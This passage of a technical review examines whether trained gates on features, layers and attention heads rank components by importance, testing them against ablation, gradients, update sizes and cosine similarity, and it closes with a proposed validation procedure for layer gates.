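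Total signal power was by far the most important feature by ablation, but it had the lowest sigmoid score and the second-lowest softmax score. The average rank correlation between gate scores and ablation was −0.61 for the sigmoid gates and −0.56 for the softmax gates, and the correlation was negative in all nine seeds. The gated networks performed similarly to the ungated ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.792 for sigmoid gates and 0.761 for softmax gates, compared with 0.791 without gates.

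Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built the score. With the gates alone, the correlations weakened to −0.30 and −0.21. Standardising gives every feature the same standard deviation but not the same average absolute value. That average is about 0.80 for a normally distributed feature, but 0.33 for one that is usually 0 and equals 3 or −3 in a ninth of cases. The second feature would get a much lower score even if both had the same gate. The result doesn't depend on total signal power alone, since the correlation was still −0.41 for both kinds of gate when that feature was excluded.

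Redundancy may explain why removing some features with high gates had little effect. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal oscillates, so a retrained network can probably use one in place of the other. (Redundancy also reversed the ranking in the three-layer example under Derivation 4.) The researchers removed only one feature at a time, so we don't know how removing both would affect performance.

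That still doesn't explain the low gate on total signal power. The most likely reason is that the inference network can multiply a feature back up after a gate has turned it down, so a low gate needn't lose any information. The gate on one feature can also carry information about another, because the gates depend on the sample and the small network sees all seven features. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier work in which jointly trained selectors encoded predictions in this way, but they don't claim to know what their own gates tracked.

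These findings carry over to layers only in part. The rescaling symmetry gives layer gates a similar freedom only when they train together with the weights, and a fixed scalar gate can't pass on information about individual samples. The study also compared gate values with retrain-based ablation, not removal from a finished model, and used the same seven retrained networks per seed for both kinds of gate. It shows that training for accuracy does not guarantee that gates rank components by importance, but −0.61 is not an estimate of the correlation we should expect for layers.

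### Consistent scores can be consistently wrong

The sigmoid and softmax gates agreed with each other (rank correlation 0.64) much better than with ablation. Their agreement doesn't confirm that both found the important features, because measurements can be consistent and still share the same error.

Both kinds of gate were applied to the same features, and the inference network could compensate for changes in the scale of either, so anything that biased one could bias the other in the same direction. Both scores are also multiplied by each feature's average absolute value, which does not depend on the gates. The two versions would therefore have ranked the features identically even if the gates had learned nothing and all stayed at the same value.

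If the residual stream grows with depth in every training run, deeper layers may always end up with larger gates. Rankings from different seeds would then agree closely, whatever the layers' ablation effects. Shi and colleagues found high overlap between seeds and datasets, which is evidence of this kind of consistency. Their experiments with frozen matrices are a better test of validity, because they changed what the model was allowed to learn and measured the result.

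Consistency is still worth checking, because a lack of it can rule a score out. If the ranking changes substantially between seeds while the ablation effects stay the same, most of those rankings must not match the ablation effects.

### Layer scores that agree somewhat better

Some scores that aren't gates do track ablation. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to rank documents, and compared changes in attention during fine-tuning with the results of "keep" and "omit" tests on windows of neighbouring layers. For windows of three and four layers, the rank correlations ran from 0.06 to 0.82 when only the window was fine-tuned ("keep") and from −0.39 to −0.80 when it was left out ("omit"). Negative values mean agreement in the "omit" test, because leaving out an important window lowers performance.

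The range is wide, as it was for the mixing weights in the SUPERB study. The correlations were slightly lower for smaller windows, which the paper attributes to redundant components that compensate for small ablations. If so, agreement could be even weaker for single layers.

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) compares a score for each layer with the damage from removing that layer. The score measures how far the layer's contraction factor, which describes how the layer shrinks or amplifies errors that pass through it, is from 1. In LLaMA-2-7B, the score had a correlation of 0.46 with the damage (p = 0.01), so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between layers.

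The same comparison would be easy to make for trained gates, because measuring single-layer ablation effects takes few evaluations. Molchanov and colleagues' correlations above 0.93 are no substitute for that comparison, because they came from gradients at gates fixed at 1, on single filters in image networks. Training scalar gates on a frozen language model would avoid two likely causes of the disagreement in the EEG study, since the weights couldn't compensate for a low gate and the gates couldn't encode the input. Layers would still be redundant with each other, so the gates might agree with ablation better than the EEG gates did but still rank some layers wrongly.

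## Is ablation a sound standard for judging gates?

Researchers who compare gates with ablation usually treat ablation as the standard, since it directly tests what a model does without a layer. But the damage from removing a layer also depends on how the rest of the model responds, what replaces the layer, and whether the model is retrained afterwards. Ablation may therefore be the source of some disagreements between the two methods.

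### Later layers can make up for a missing one

A branch affects the model's prediction both directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later branches. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured these effects in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that the model completes with a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and tracked the score of the model's top-ranked token.

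To find a branch's direct effect, they converted its output into token scores on its own:

$$\mathrm{DE}^{(l)} = \left[\frac{a^{(l)}}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U\right]_i$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the branch's output, and $\sigma$ is the number that the final normalisation divides the stream by in an ordinary run. $G$ is that normalisation's learned scale, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into one score per token, and $i$ is the top-ranked token. Because $\sigma$ stays fixed, the direct effects of the embedding and all the branches add up to the token's score.

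To measure the total effect, they replaced the branch's output with its output on a different prompt, let the later layers recompute, and recorded the change in the same score, averaged over 15 replacement prompts. This is an ablation effect, measured on a token's score instead of the loss.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a branch was smaller than the direct effect. We might expect it to be at least as large, because removing a branch also deprives later layers of input they normally use. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

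One reason was that other attention branches partly took over. In one example, when the researchers removed layer 18's attention output, layer 20's attention branch raised the top token's score more than before. They call this self-repair the Hydra effect. Late MLP branches, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less when the attention branch that had raised it was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

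Some researchers had attributed self-repair to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout. The 70% figure comes from one model and one kind of prompt, so it may not apply elsewhere.

Self-repair affects both gates and ablation. A gate's gradient includes the response of all later layers, so it is the slope of the total effect, not the direct effect. If only one gate moves, self-repair alone therefore doesn't explain a disagreement between the gate and ablation. But when several gates train together, the layers that do the repairing may also be turned down.

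Suppose layer A directly adds 10 to a score, and a later layer restores 7 of this if A is missing. Layer B adds 5, and nothing replaces it. Removing A alone lowers the score by 3 and removing B alone lowers it by 5, so ablation ranks B higher. If halving the later layer's gate also halves the repair, removing A then lowers the score by 6.5, more than removing B does. Gates trained under a sparsity penalty could rank A higher for this reason, and both rankings would be correct for the conditions in which they arose.

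Later work has found other forms of compensation. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's experiments, the next feed-forward branch added back about a third of a removed layer's output. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that several components can compensate for one another. Ye trained ten four-layer transformers to sort short lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Some attention heads and MLPs had large gradients, but removing them did little damage.

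Removing these components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, accuracy rose by an average of 0.5 points when Ye removed them one at a time, but fell from 73% to zero when he removed them all.

Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the separate results predict, but he divides it by the average single loss rather than the sum. He counts 35 such heads across the ten models, or 3.5 per model, so if the sets contained no MLPs, the single losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss would then be about four times their sum, which is still a large gap that single ablation can't detect.

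### The replacement can do damage of its own

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can reduce performance. Deletion removes information about the current input that later layers need, and only this part of the damage reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing gives later layers misleading information, either because the replacement resembles the output for a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the stream in a way that never occurred in training.

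Replacing a layer's output with zeros can cause spoofing if the layer never produces anything like a zero vector. The average output is often closer to normal, but it can be unnatural too. For example, if a layer adds 5 in some direction on half of its inputs and −5 on the rest, its average in that direction is 0, which it never adds on any input.

Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

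$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary prediction, and $M(x; a)$ is its prediction when the component's output is always $a$. No uninformative replacement does less damage than the best constant. If a method draws its replacement at random without looking at the input, its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them.

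One study compared several kinds of ablation on heads and MLP branches of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The study used counterfactual ablation as a reference, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This removes the information the task depends on and keeps most of the context.

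| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on a random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a constant vector instead of zeros could avoid almost nine-tenths of the damage, even though a constant carries no information about the input. Zero ablation also produced the ranking of components least similar to the reference ranking. Closing a gate amounts to zero ablation, so both methods could rate a layer as vital when the model only needs a constant vector from it.

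We can remove this problem by having a closed gate replace the layer's output with a constant $a$ instead of zeros. The gated layer then adds $g f(h) + (1-g)a$ to the stream. Closing the gate is a mean ablation if $a$ is the layer's average output, and an optimal ablation if $a$ is the best constant. Optimal ablation requires an optimisation for each layer, and the best constant can change when other gates close.

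Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced a layer's weights instead of its output. For each layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers, he used the average of the neighbouring layers' weights:

$$W_l \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\,(W_{l-1} + W_{l+1})$$

The resulting changes in perplexity ranged from a fall of 0.6% at layer 17 to a rise of 63,419% at layer 11. But the altered layer still computes something from its input, so this procedure tests whether a particular mixture of weights can perform the layer's function, not what happens without the layer.

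The result also depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons in the neighbouring layers. Reordering the neurons in layer 12's MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change the original model's predictions, but it does change which neurons are averaged together, and so the measured importance of layer 11. Two models that compute the same function can therefore get different scores, much as they can have different gate values because of the rescaling symmetry.

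Wietrzykowski's measurements have other weaknesses. He calculated perplexity on only ten sentences, so the difference of 0.6% is weak evidence that the model would perform better without layer 17. The first and last layers both scored exactly 0.0, but each has only one neighbour, so the experiment may not have changed them. When he added noise to the last layer's weights instead, perplexity rose from 22.6 to 1,289, so a gate that rated that layer as important would probably be right, despite the layer's score of zero.

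### Removing a branch before training asks something else

Removing a branch from a trained model tests how much that model relies on it. To test whether a model can learn to work without the branch, researchers can leave it out before training. Ikeda and colleagues left out feed-forward branches in this way, but they also widened the remaining ones.

In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, keeping feed-forward branches in only the middle 70% of layers improved results by an average of 1.29% over the standard design. The gains were 0.69% with the branches in the first 70% of layers and 0.52% with them in the last 70%. The model could therefore do without feed-forward branches in its outermost layers. Yet in the trained Qwen3-8B, removing the first layer did by far the most damage. That experiment also removed attention, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But both could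 hold for the same branch, because later layers may come to depend on an early branch during training even if they could have learned to perform its function without it.

Ikeda and colleagues also calculated a score for each layer. They divided the fall in performance from removing a group of feed-forward branches equally among the layers that lost them. For example, if removing 20 branches lowered performance by 2.04%, each of those layers scored 0.102. They then averaged each layer's scores over the models in which its branch was missing. The middle layers generally scored highest, and the very first and last layers scored below average.

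This method would favour the middle layers even if position made no difference. Models that kept few of the branches usually did worse than the standard design, and those that kept 70% to 90% tended to do better. A middle layer's branch was missing only from models that kept half or fewer, while an outer layer's branch was also missing from models that kept 70% to 90%.

In a hypothetical ten-layer model, keeping three branches lowers performance by 2% and keeping nine raises it by 2%, regardless of which layers they are in. A middle layer scores $2/7 \approx 0.29$ because its branch is missing only from models with three branches. If the first layer's branch is missing equally often from both kinds of model, its score is the average of 0.29 and −2, or −0.86. The results for the 1.2-billion-parameter model are better evidence because they compare different placements of the same number of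 branches, which avoids this problem.

Training a model after removing layers can also erase much of the difference between good and bad choices of layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) pruned LLaMA3-8B and then fine-tuned it with LoRA. With 25% of the layers removed, even random choices performed competitively. At 50%, the choice mattered much more. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 42.2 without the layers whose removal reduced accuracy least, and 20.5 when the removed layers were chosen at random.

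The right test for a gate depends on whether the model's weights were frozen while the gate was trained. If they were, we should compare the gate with the effect of removing the layer from the finished model. If the weights were trained too, other layers could compensate for a layer as its gate value fell, so ablation with retraining is the closer match.

### Gradients, weight changes and ablation measure different things

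One could still hope that all these scores are imperfect estimates of a single underlying importance. Abbes and colleagues argue against this by defining three scores for layer $l$ as different functions of the loss:

$$I_g = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L(\theta; x) \rVert, \qquad I_\Delta = \lVert \theta_l^* - \theta_l \rVert, \qquad I_a = L(\theta \setminus l) - L(\theta)$$

The gradient score $I_g$ is the steepness of the loss at the current weights $\theta$. The change score $I_\Delta$ is the distance the layer's weights move during fine-tuning to reach $\theta_l^*$. The ablation score $I_a$ is the ablation effect.

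A quadratic example shows how the effects of fine-tuning and ablation can differ. Suppose each layer has one weight, $\theta = 2$, and the loss has slope $s$ and curvature $c$ at that value. Fine-tuning moves the weight by $s/c$, and setting it to 0 raises the loss by $-2s + 2c$.

| Layer | Slope | Curvature | Gradient score | Change score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
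| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Layer A has the higher gradient and ablation scores, but layer B changes more in fine-tuning because its loss curve is flatter. The measures rank the layers differently even without measurement error. A trained gate is another function of the loss, so its ranking may also differ from ablation's.

The measured rankings support this argument. In transformers, the gradient score had an average rank correlation of 0.47 with ablation and −0.66 with the size of LoRA updates. Independent noise in two estimates of the same quantity would push their correlation towards zero, but wouldn't make it consistently negative. Noise therefore doesn't easily explain why ablation and update size were negatively correlated in all but the two largest transformers.

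State-space models behaved differently. Instead of using attention, they carry information forward in a running state that they update at each token. In the Mamba models tested, the layers whose removal did the most damage also tended to receive the largest updates. The correlation between damage and update size was 0.54 in RWKV, another recurrent design, but close to zero (−0.02) in Falcon-Mamba-7B.

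Zamba2, which mixes the two designs, had a correlation of only 0.05. Its attention blocks make up 16.7% of its layers and received 36.3% of the total LoRA update, but accounted for 10.4% of the total ablation effect. A score that works as a stand-in for ablation in one architecture may therefore fail in another.

Abbes and colleagues checked whether LoRA caused the pattern by repeating the comparison with full fine-tuning on 13 models, and the correlations kept their signs. With the first layer left out, the correlations in transformers weakened but stayed negative up to 14 billion parameters.

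They also offer a theorem to explain why early transformer layers have large ablation effects. Under its assumptions, the first half of the network has at least this share of the total effect:

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\kappa$ is roughly how many times larger the first layer's output is than the others', and $\beta$ limits how strongly each layer responds to changes in its input. With 36 layers and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees even half of the total only if $\kappa$ exceeds 1,100, so the measurements are much stronger evidence for the pattern than the theorem is.

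The difference between scores also has practical effects. The researchers trained LoRA updates in a few layers on one task and then on a second, and measured how much perplexity on the first task rose. In transformers, it rose to 3.24 times its earlier value when they used the layers with the largest updates, and to 2.33 times with the smallest. In state-space models, the figures were 2.11 and 2.00, a difference consistent with chance.

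Large updates were also a poor guide to where training helps. In 24 comparisons on six transformers, with each comparison covering ten tasks, training only the layers with the largest updates beat training only those with the smallest on about a quarter of the tasks.

### Gradients and ablation can diverge by layer

In Ye's small transformers, the agreement between gradients and ablation also depended on the task. For each of a model's 20 components, he compared the size of the weight gradient with the damage from mean ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for models that reversed lists and 0.27 for models that sorted them. Among the sorting models, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice between zeros and the mean doesn't explain the difference between tasks.

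In the sorting models, heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients but cause little damage when removed, while heads in the fourth layer tended to have small gradients but cause a lot of damage. The average gradient was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the fourth. Depth may therefore affect the size of a gradient separately from any effect on importance, as it can for a gate.

Ye treats ablation as the correct ranking and concludes that gradients overvalue the early heads. His pruning results only partly support this. In separate tests on each model, he removed the two components that gradients most overvalued relative to ablation and the two they most undervalued. In the reversal models, removing the undervalued pair did more damage, lowering accuracy by 36.4 points compared with 10.1. But in the sorting models, removing the overvalued pair did more damage, lowering accuracy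 by 25.4 points compared with 13.9.

The results varied widely between models, so the order could change in a larger sample. On average, though, gradients better identified which of these two pairs the sorting models needed. The components that ablation ranked low were dispensable one at a time but not together. Single ablation failed in the same way in the three-layer example under Derivation 4.

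These experiments don't test trained gates. A gate's gradient reflects only the effect of scaling a branch's output, while Ye measured the gradients of many individual weights. His models are also tiny and solve artificial tasks, so the correlations may be quite different in a large language model.

### A small change to the stream can matter a great deal

Another common score measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, so a layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0. Its advantage is that one pass over the data is enough to score all layers. Hinostroza and colleagues compared it with the fall in accuracy from removing each of 28 middle layers in three language models, on ten datasets.

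Layers that turned the stream more tended to cause more damage when removed, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average, and to chance on one science test.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that removing the lowest-scoring layer can take a transformer from perfect accuracy to getting every answer wrong. They construct such a transformer for any small positive value of that layer's score. Later layers amplify the small change that this layer makes, while other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer. A layer with a small gate can likewise have a large effect if later layers amplify its change.

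Part of the mismatch in real models comes from differences between datasets. A layer's cosine score hardly varied from one dataset to another, while the damage from removing the layer varied a lot. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems and by about 1% on a set of programming tasks. A single score per layer, including one from a single set of trained gates, can't match both results.

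The results of ablation also depend on how performance is measured. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B one layer at a time, retesting the remaining layers after each removal. When they chose layers by the effect on accuracy in each task's training examples, the pruned models averaged 67.49 over eight tests, compared with 69.99 for the full model. Choosing by cosine similarity gave 59.54.

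But choosing layers by how much their removal affects perplexity, which is also a form of ablation, gave only 54.88. Ablation with an unsuitable performance measure did worse here than a rough proxy.

### Which disagreements count against gates?

The clearest evidence against a gate is a low value for a layer whose removal alone severely damages the model's performance, when both are measured on the same kind of text with the same loss. Self-repair can't explain this result, because it reduces the damage. Spoofing might, so we should repeat the ablation, replacing the layer's output with its average or an optimal constant. If the damage remains, the model uses information from that layer, and the low gate value understates how much the model depends on it. If the damage largely disappears, the model mainly needed a constant vector from the layer. The gate value still fails to predict the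 effect of zeroing, but it may correctly indicate that the layer carries little information.

Gates can be inaccurate measures of a single layer's importance and still be useful for choosing a set of layers to remove. We could test this by removing the layers with low gates together. If the model still performed well, that would support the gates only as a way of choosing that set.

A high gate on a layer whose removal does little damage is harder to judge. Other layers may compensate for the loss, as in Ye's sorting models. If removing all these layers together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, single ablation misses this redundancy. This doesn't prove that training kept the gate high because of the redundancy, since the gate may have started near 1 and barely moved. Redundancy is a more convincing explanation if gates are lower on other layers that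 can be removed together without much damage.

Retraining can rule out redundancy as the explanation for a low gate score. In the EEG study, the remaining features could not make up for the loss of total signal power, so that feature's low gate score is evidence against using gate scores to measure importance.

Disagreement with direct effects, gradients, update sizes or cosine similarity is much weaker evidence against a gate than disagreement with ablation, because each of these measures can differ from the ablation effect for reasons unrelated to gates. For the same reason, agreement with one of them can't replace the missing comparison with ablation.

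## How can a claim based on gates be made testable?

A claim based on gates is testable if it predicts the result of an experiment other than the training that set the gates. The most developed attempt to make such predictions is *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025), which puts a gate on every attention head of a frozen language model and trains the gates twice, under opposite penalties. It uses the two results to predict whether removing a head will harm the model, help it or make no difference.

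### Training the same gates under opposite penalties

Each gate lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a head's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Nam and colleagues look for the gates that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

Here $G_{l,h}$ is the gate on head $h$ in layer $l$, and $P(y \mid x; G)$ is the probability the gated model assigns to the target text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a gate back to its trainable parameter, which is clipped to a fixed range so that the penalty can't outweigh the prediction loss. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0.

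A gate can also stay high when nothing moves it, so the researchers first train the gates without a penalty. They then continue training from that result twice, once with positive $\lambda$ to get the gates $G^+$ and once with negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. Because both runs share a starting point, differences between them should come from the penalty.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Predicted effect of removing the head |
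|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | Almost no change |

A head with $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.1$ scores 0.1 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.81 for irrelevance. The paper's text prints the irrelevance formula with $G^+$ and $G^-$ swapped, which would give this head 0.01. The labels also vary between sources. In a software package for the method, PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, "interfering" means high in one run and low in the other, and "irrelevant" means low in both, which is the reverse of the paper. Reporting both gate values along with the label is safer.

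How much a head must matter for its gate to stay open depends on $\lambda$. In the run that closes gates, the penalty pushes the trainable parameter toward closing with a constant gradient of size $|\lambda|$. The opposing gradient from the prediction loss is $g(1-g)$ times the slope of the loss with respect to the gate value $g$. Since $g(1-g)$ never exceeds 0.25, the loss can hold a gate open only if that slope exceeds $4|\lambda|$ in size at some value of $g$. "Irrelevant" therefore means that the head's effect was too small to offset the penalty used, and a weaker penalty might have left its gate open.

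Clipping can cause the opposite mistake. If the clipping limit is 4, the penalty has no effect on a gate above 0.982. A gate that is above this value after the first stage can stay high, and so count as facilitating, even if its head does nothing.

### Do the roles predict the effect of removing heads?

Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematical reasoning, syntax and common sense. They trained gates with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

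To check the roles, they ranked the heads by each score. Going down each ranking, they set gates to 1 and then to 0 and compared the log-probability of the target text, keeping the other gates at their $G^+$ values. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left.

This is good evidence that the scores contain causal information, but it mainly tests the direction of the effect, not whether heads with higher scores have larger effects. The results also apply to a model whose gates had already turned down the interfering heads. A claim about the original model would require starting with every gate at 1.

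They also compared the gates with causal mediation analysis, which copies a head's output from one prompt into another and measures whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the heads this method identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, each head's score was its highest from 10 or 20 runs, which shows whether the head ever took part in a working set but not how often.

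Their hardest test used a task on which the gates had not trained. They took six simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, and wrote each one in two formats, with ten examples or with an instruction. They then trained gates on five tasks to preserve performance in one format and destroy it in the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(G; \text{format to keep}) - \mathcal{L}(G; \text{format to forget})$$

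On the sixth task, performance collapsed in the format that the gates were trained to forget. Performance in the other format was less predictable. When the held-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92% under gates trained to keep that format, but accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21% under gates trained to keep instructions. The researchers judged that the kept format held up in three of the six tasks for instructions and four of the six for examples. The two sets of heads are therefore only partly separate.

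### Roles change from run to run

The table shows how often a head's score for a role reached 0.5, as a range over the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
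| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

On the syntax task, 25.6% of heads counted as facilitating. If that share of heads had been chosen at random in each run, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once and practically none in all ten runs. The roles are therefore more stable than chance would produce, but a role from a single run is weak evidence about a particular head, especially when the role is "interfering".

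Nam and colleagues also report correlations of at least 0.949 between models. Because those models have different numbers of heads, the correlations can only show that the scores are distributed similarly, not that the same heads have the same roles.

Redundancy is one likely reason for the variation between runs. Suppose that either of two heads is enough for a task, so that the loss is

$$L = (1-g_1)(1-g_2)$$

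The slopes that hold the first and second gates open are $1-g_2$ and $1-g_1$, respectively. If the second gate happens to be slightly higher, the slope holding the first open is smaller, so the first gate falls further, which increases the slope holding the second open. The run that closes gates therefore ends with one head's gate open and the other's closed, and a small difference in starting values or noise determines which. In the run that opens gates, both stay open. The method then classifies one head as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, although they do the same job.

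Ablating one head at a time would miss this redundancy, but training the gates repeatedly hints at it, because the two heads swap roles between runs. Nam and colleagues therefore recommend training the gates several times. They also warn that the method identifies which heads matter, but not why they matter or what they compute.

*HydraHead* instead holds the outputs of later attention branches at their original values when it replaces one head's output, so later heads can't compensate. This reveals the effect of a head whose backup becomes active only when that head is removed. It doesn't help in the example above, where both heads were already performing the task and either was enough.

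### An application to overconfident errors

In October 2026, Ren, Li and colleagues used the method in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* to look for heads that cause confident mistakes. They sorted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions into four classes by whether the answer was correct and whether the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5. For each class, they trained gates with the model's own answers as targets. They then combined the heads that facilitated confident errors with those that did not facilitate confident correct answers, ranked them, and set the top eight or ten to zero.

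With LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, the new method's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.049. The gap was 0.057 with temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales the model's confidence without changing its answers. Accuracy was 61.2% with the new method and 60.1% with temperature scaling. Both differences are smaller than the new method's reported standard deviations, which were 0.009 for the gap and 6.3 percentage points for accuracy.

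It is even less clear that the method found heads that cause overconfidence. When Ren and colleagues removed only the heads that facilitated confident errors, accuracy fell to 20.4%. Removing random heads gave 21.1%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. They call the random set "size-matched" without saying which set it matches. The drop to around the level of guessing suggests that the random set contained far more than ten of the model's 1,024 heads.

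The missing control is therefore a comparison with random sets of ten heads. Each should go through the same search over set sizes, because the researchers tried every size from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the best calibration.

Another problem is that the ranking uses the higher of a head's two gate values, so a head with low gates in both runs comes last. Nam and colleagues call these heads interfering, so the method is least likely to remove the heads with the best evidence of doing harm. The gates for each class were also trained on at most ten examples, very little data for 1,024 parameters. Better calibration could still be useful in practice, but it doesn't confirm that the heads have the roles inferred from their gates.

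### What carries over from heads to layers

The same two training runs work for layers, with one gate per layer or branch. This kind of selection also works on larger components. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), for example, reports which heads, neurons, and whole attention and MLP branches of GPT-2 remain after pruning.

We can't work out a layer's role by counting the roles of its heads. A gate on an attention branch acts as one shared gate on all its heads, so its slope is the sum of theirs. If three heads have slopes of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the branch's slope is zero, and the penalty could close the branch even though it contains a useful head.

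The run that pushes gates towards 1 is also less informative for layers if the gates train on ordinary text. In a converged model, gates at 1 have almost no gradient on such text (Derivation 2), so nearly all of them should stay open. Interfering layers are more likely to show up on a narrow task that differs from the training data. On ordinary text, most of the information comes from the run that closes gates, in which redundant layers affect one another as redundant heads do.

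### A procedure for layer gates

Before training any gates, researchers should write down which kind of importance they are claiming and what result would count against the claim. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) is a good example. It tests four GPT-2 heads that seem to link a verb to its subject, and states its predictions explicitly. Forcing these heads to attend to the subject or to a distracting noun should change the model's next word more than doing the same to four random heads. Forcing them to attend only to the distractor should make the model prefer the wrong continuation. A similar claim for layers would be "on news text, the lower a layer's gate, the less the loss rises when we zero that layer alone".

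The scale of a gate can change without any change in the layer's contribution. Freezing the weights, using one sigmoid gate per layer, and exempting the gates from weight decay remove the main ways this can happen.

We should then repeat the training with several random seeds, at least two starting values and at least three penalty strengths, and compare the resulting layer rankings. If two runs' gates have a rank correlation of 0.5, even perfect ablation measurements would usually correlate with a single run's gates at no more than about 0.7.

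The ablation effects need error bars too. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the effect of zeroing each of 16 heads in a transformer that classifies particle collisions, averaged over five trained models. The two most important heads scored 1.491 ± 0.051 and 1.469 ± 0.054. Both clearly matter, but the data don't show which matters more, so reversing them in a gate ranking would not be an error.

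For the main comparison, we zero each layer of the original model in turn, using text that was not used to train the gates, and calculate the rank correlation between the effects and the gate values. It helps to repeat this with mean ablation, and again with the first layer left out of the correlation, because its effect is often far larger than the others.

The next test compares the damage from removing the $k$ layers with the highest gates, the $k$ with the lowest, and many random sets of $k$. Nineteen random sets are enough for a simple test at the 5% level, because if the gates contained no information, removing the lowest-gate layers would do less damage than removing any of the 19 random sets only one time in 20. The random sets should also come from depths similar to those of the layers they are compared with. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) matches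 random sets of heads by size and layer, and finds that removing its chosen heads reduces accuracy more than removing the matched sets.

If the selected components have a larger effect than random sets, this shows that the right components were selected, but not why they matter. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found that copying the outputs of a few top-ranked heads changed both the model's answers and the rotation of its internal vectors, while copying the outputs of the same number of random heads did almost nothing. It still concludes that the rotation may not cause the answers, since both could have a common cause.

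We can also change the gates while leaving them in the model:

- Setting one gate to 0 shows how much the model needs that layer while the other gates are at their trained values. If the effect is much larger than in the original model, another layer that the gates have turned down can probably do the same job.
- Setting every gate to the average value keeps the total amount of gating but removes the differences between layers. If the loss hardly changes, those differences don't matter much.
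- Shuffling the gates keeps the same values but assigns them to the wrong layers. Trained gates should easily beat shuffled ones, because training chose them to lower the loss. Passing this test is weak evidence for the gates, but failing it is strong evidence against them.

Finally, the comparisons should use new text of the same kind and then text of a different kind, with the gates and the choice of $k$ fixed in advance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this for heads that control whether a model reports a position in its input. It selects the heads by training an on-off mask with one set of position labels, then uses the same heads with other labels.

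### How many layers are enough?

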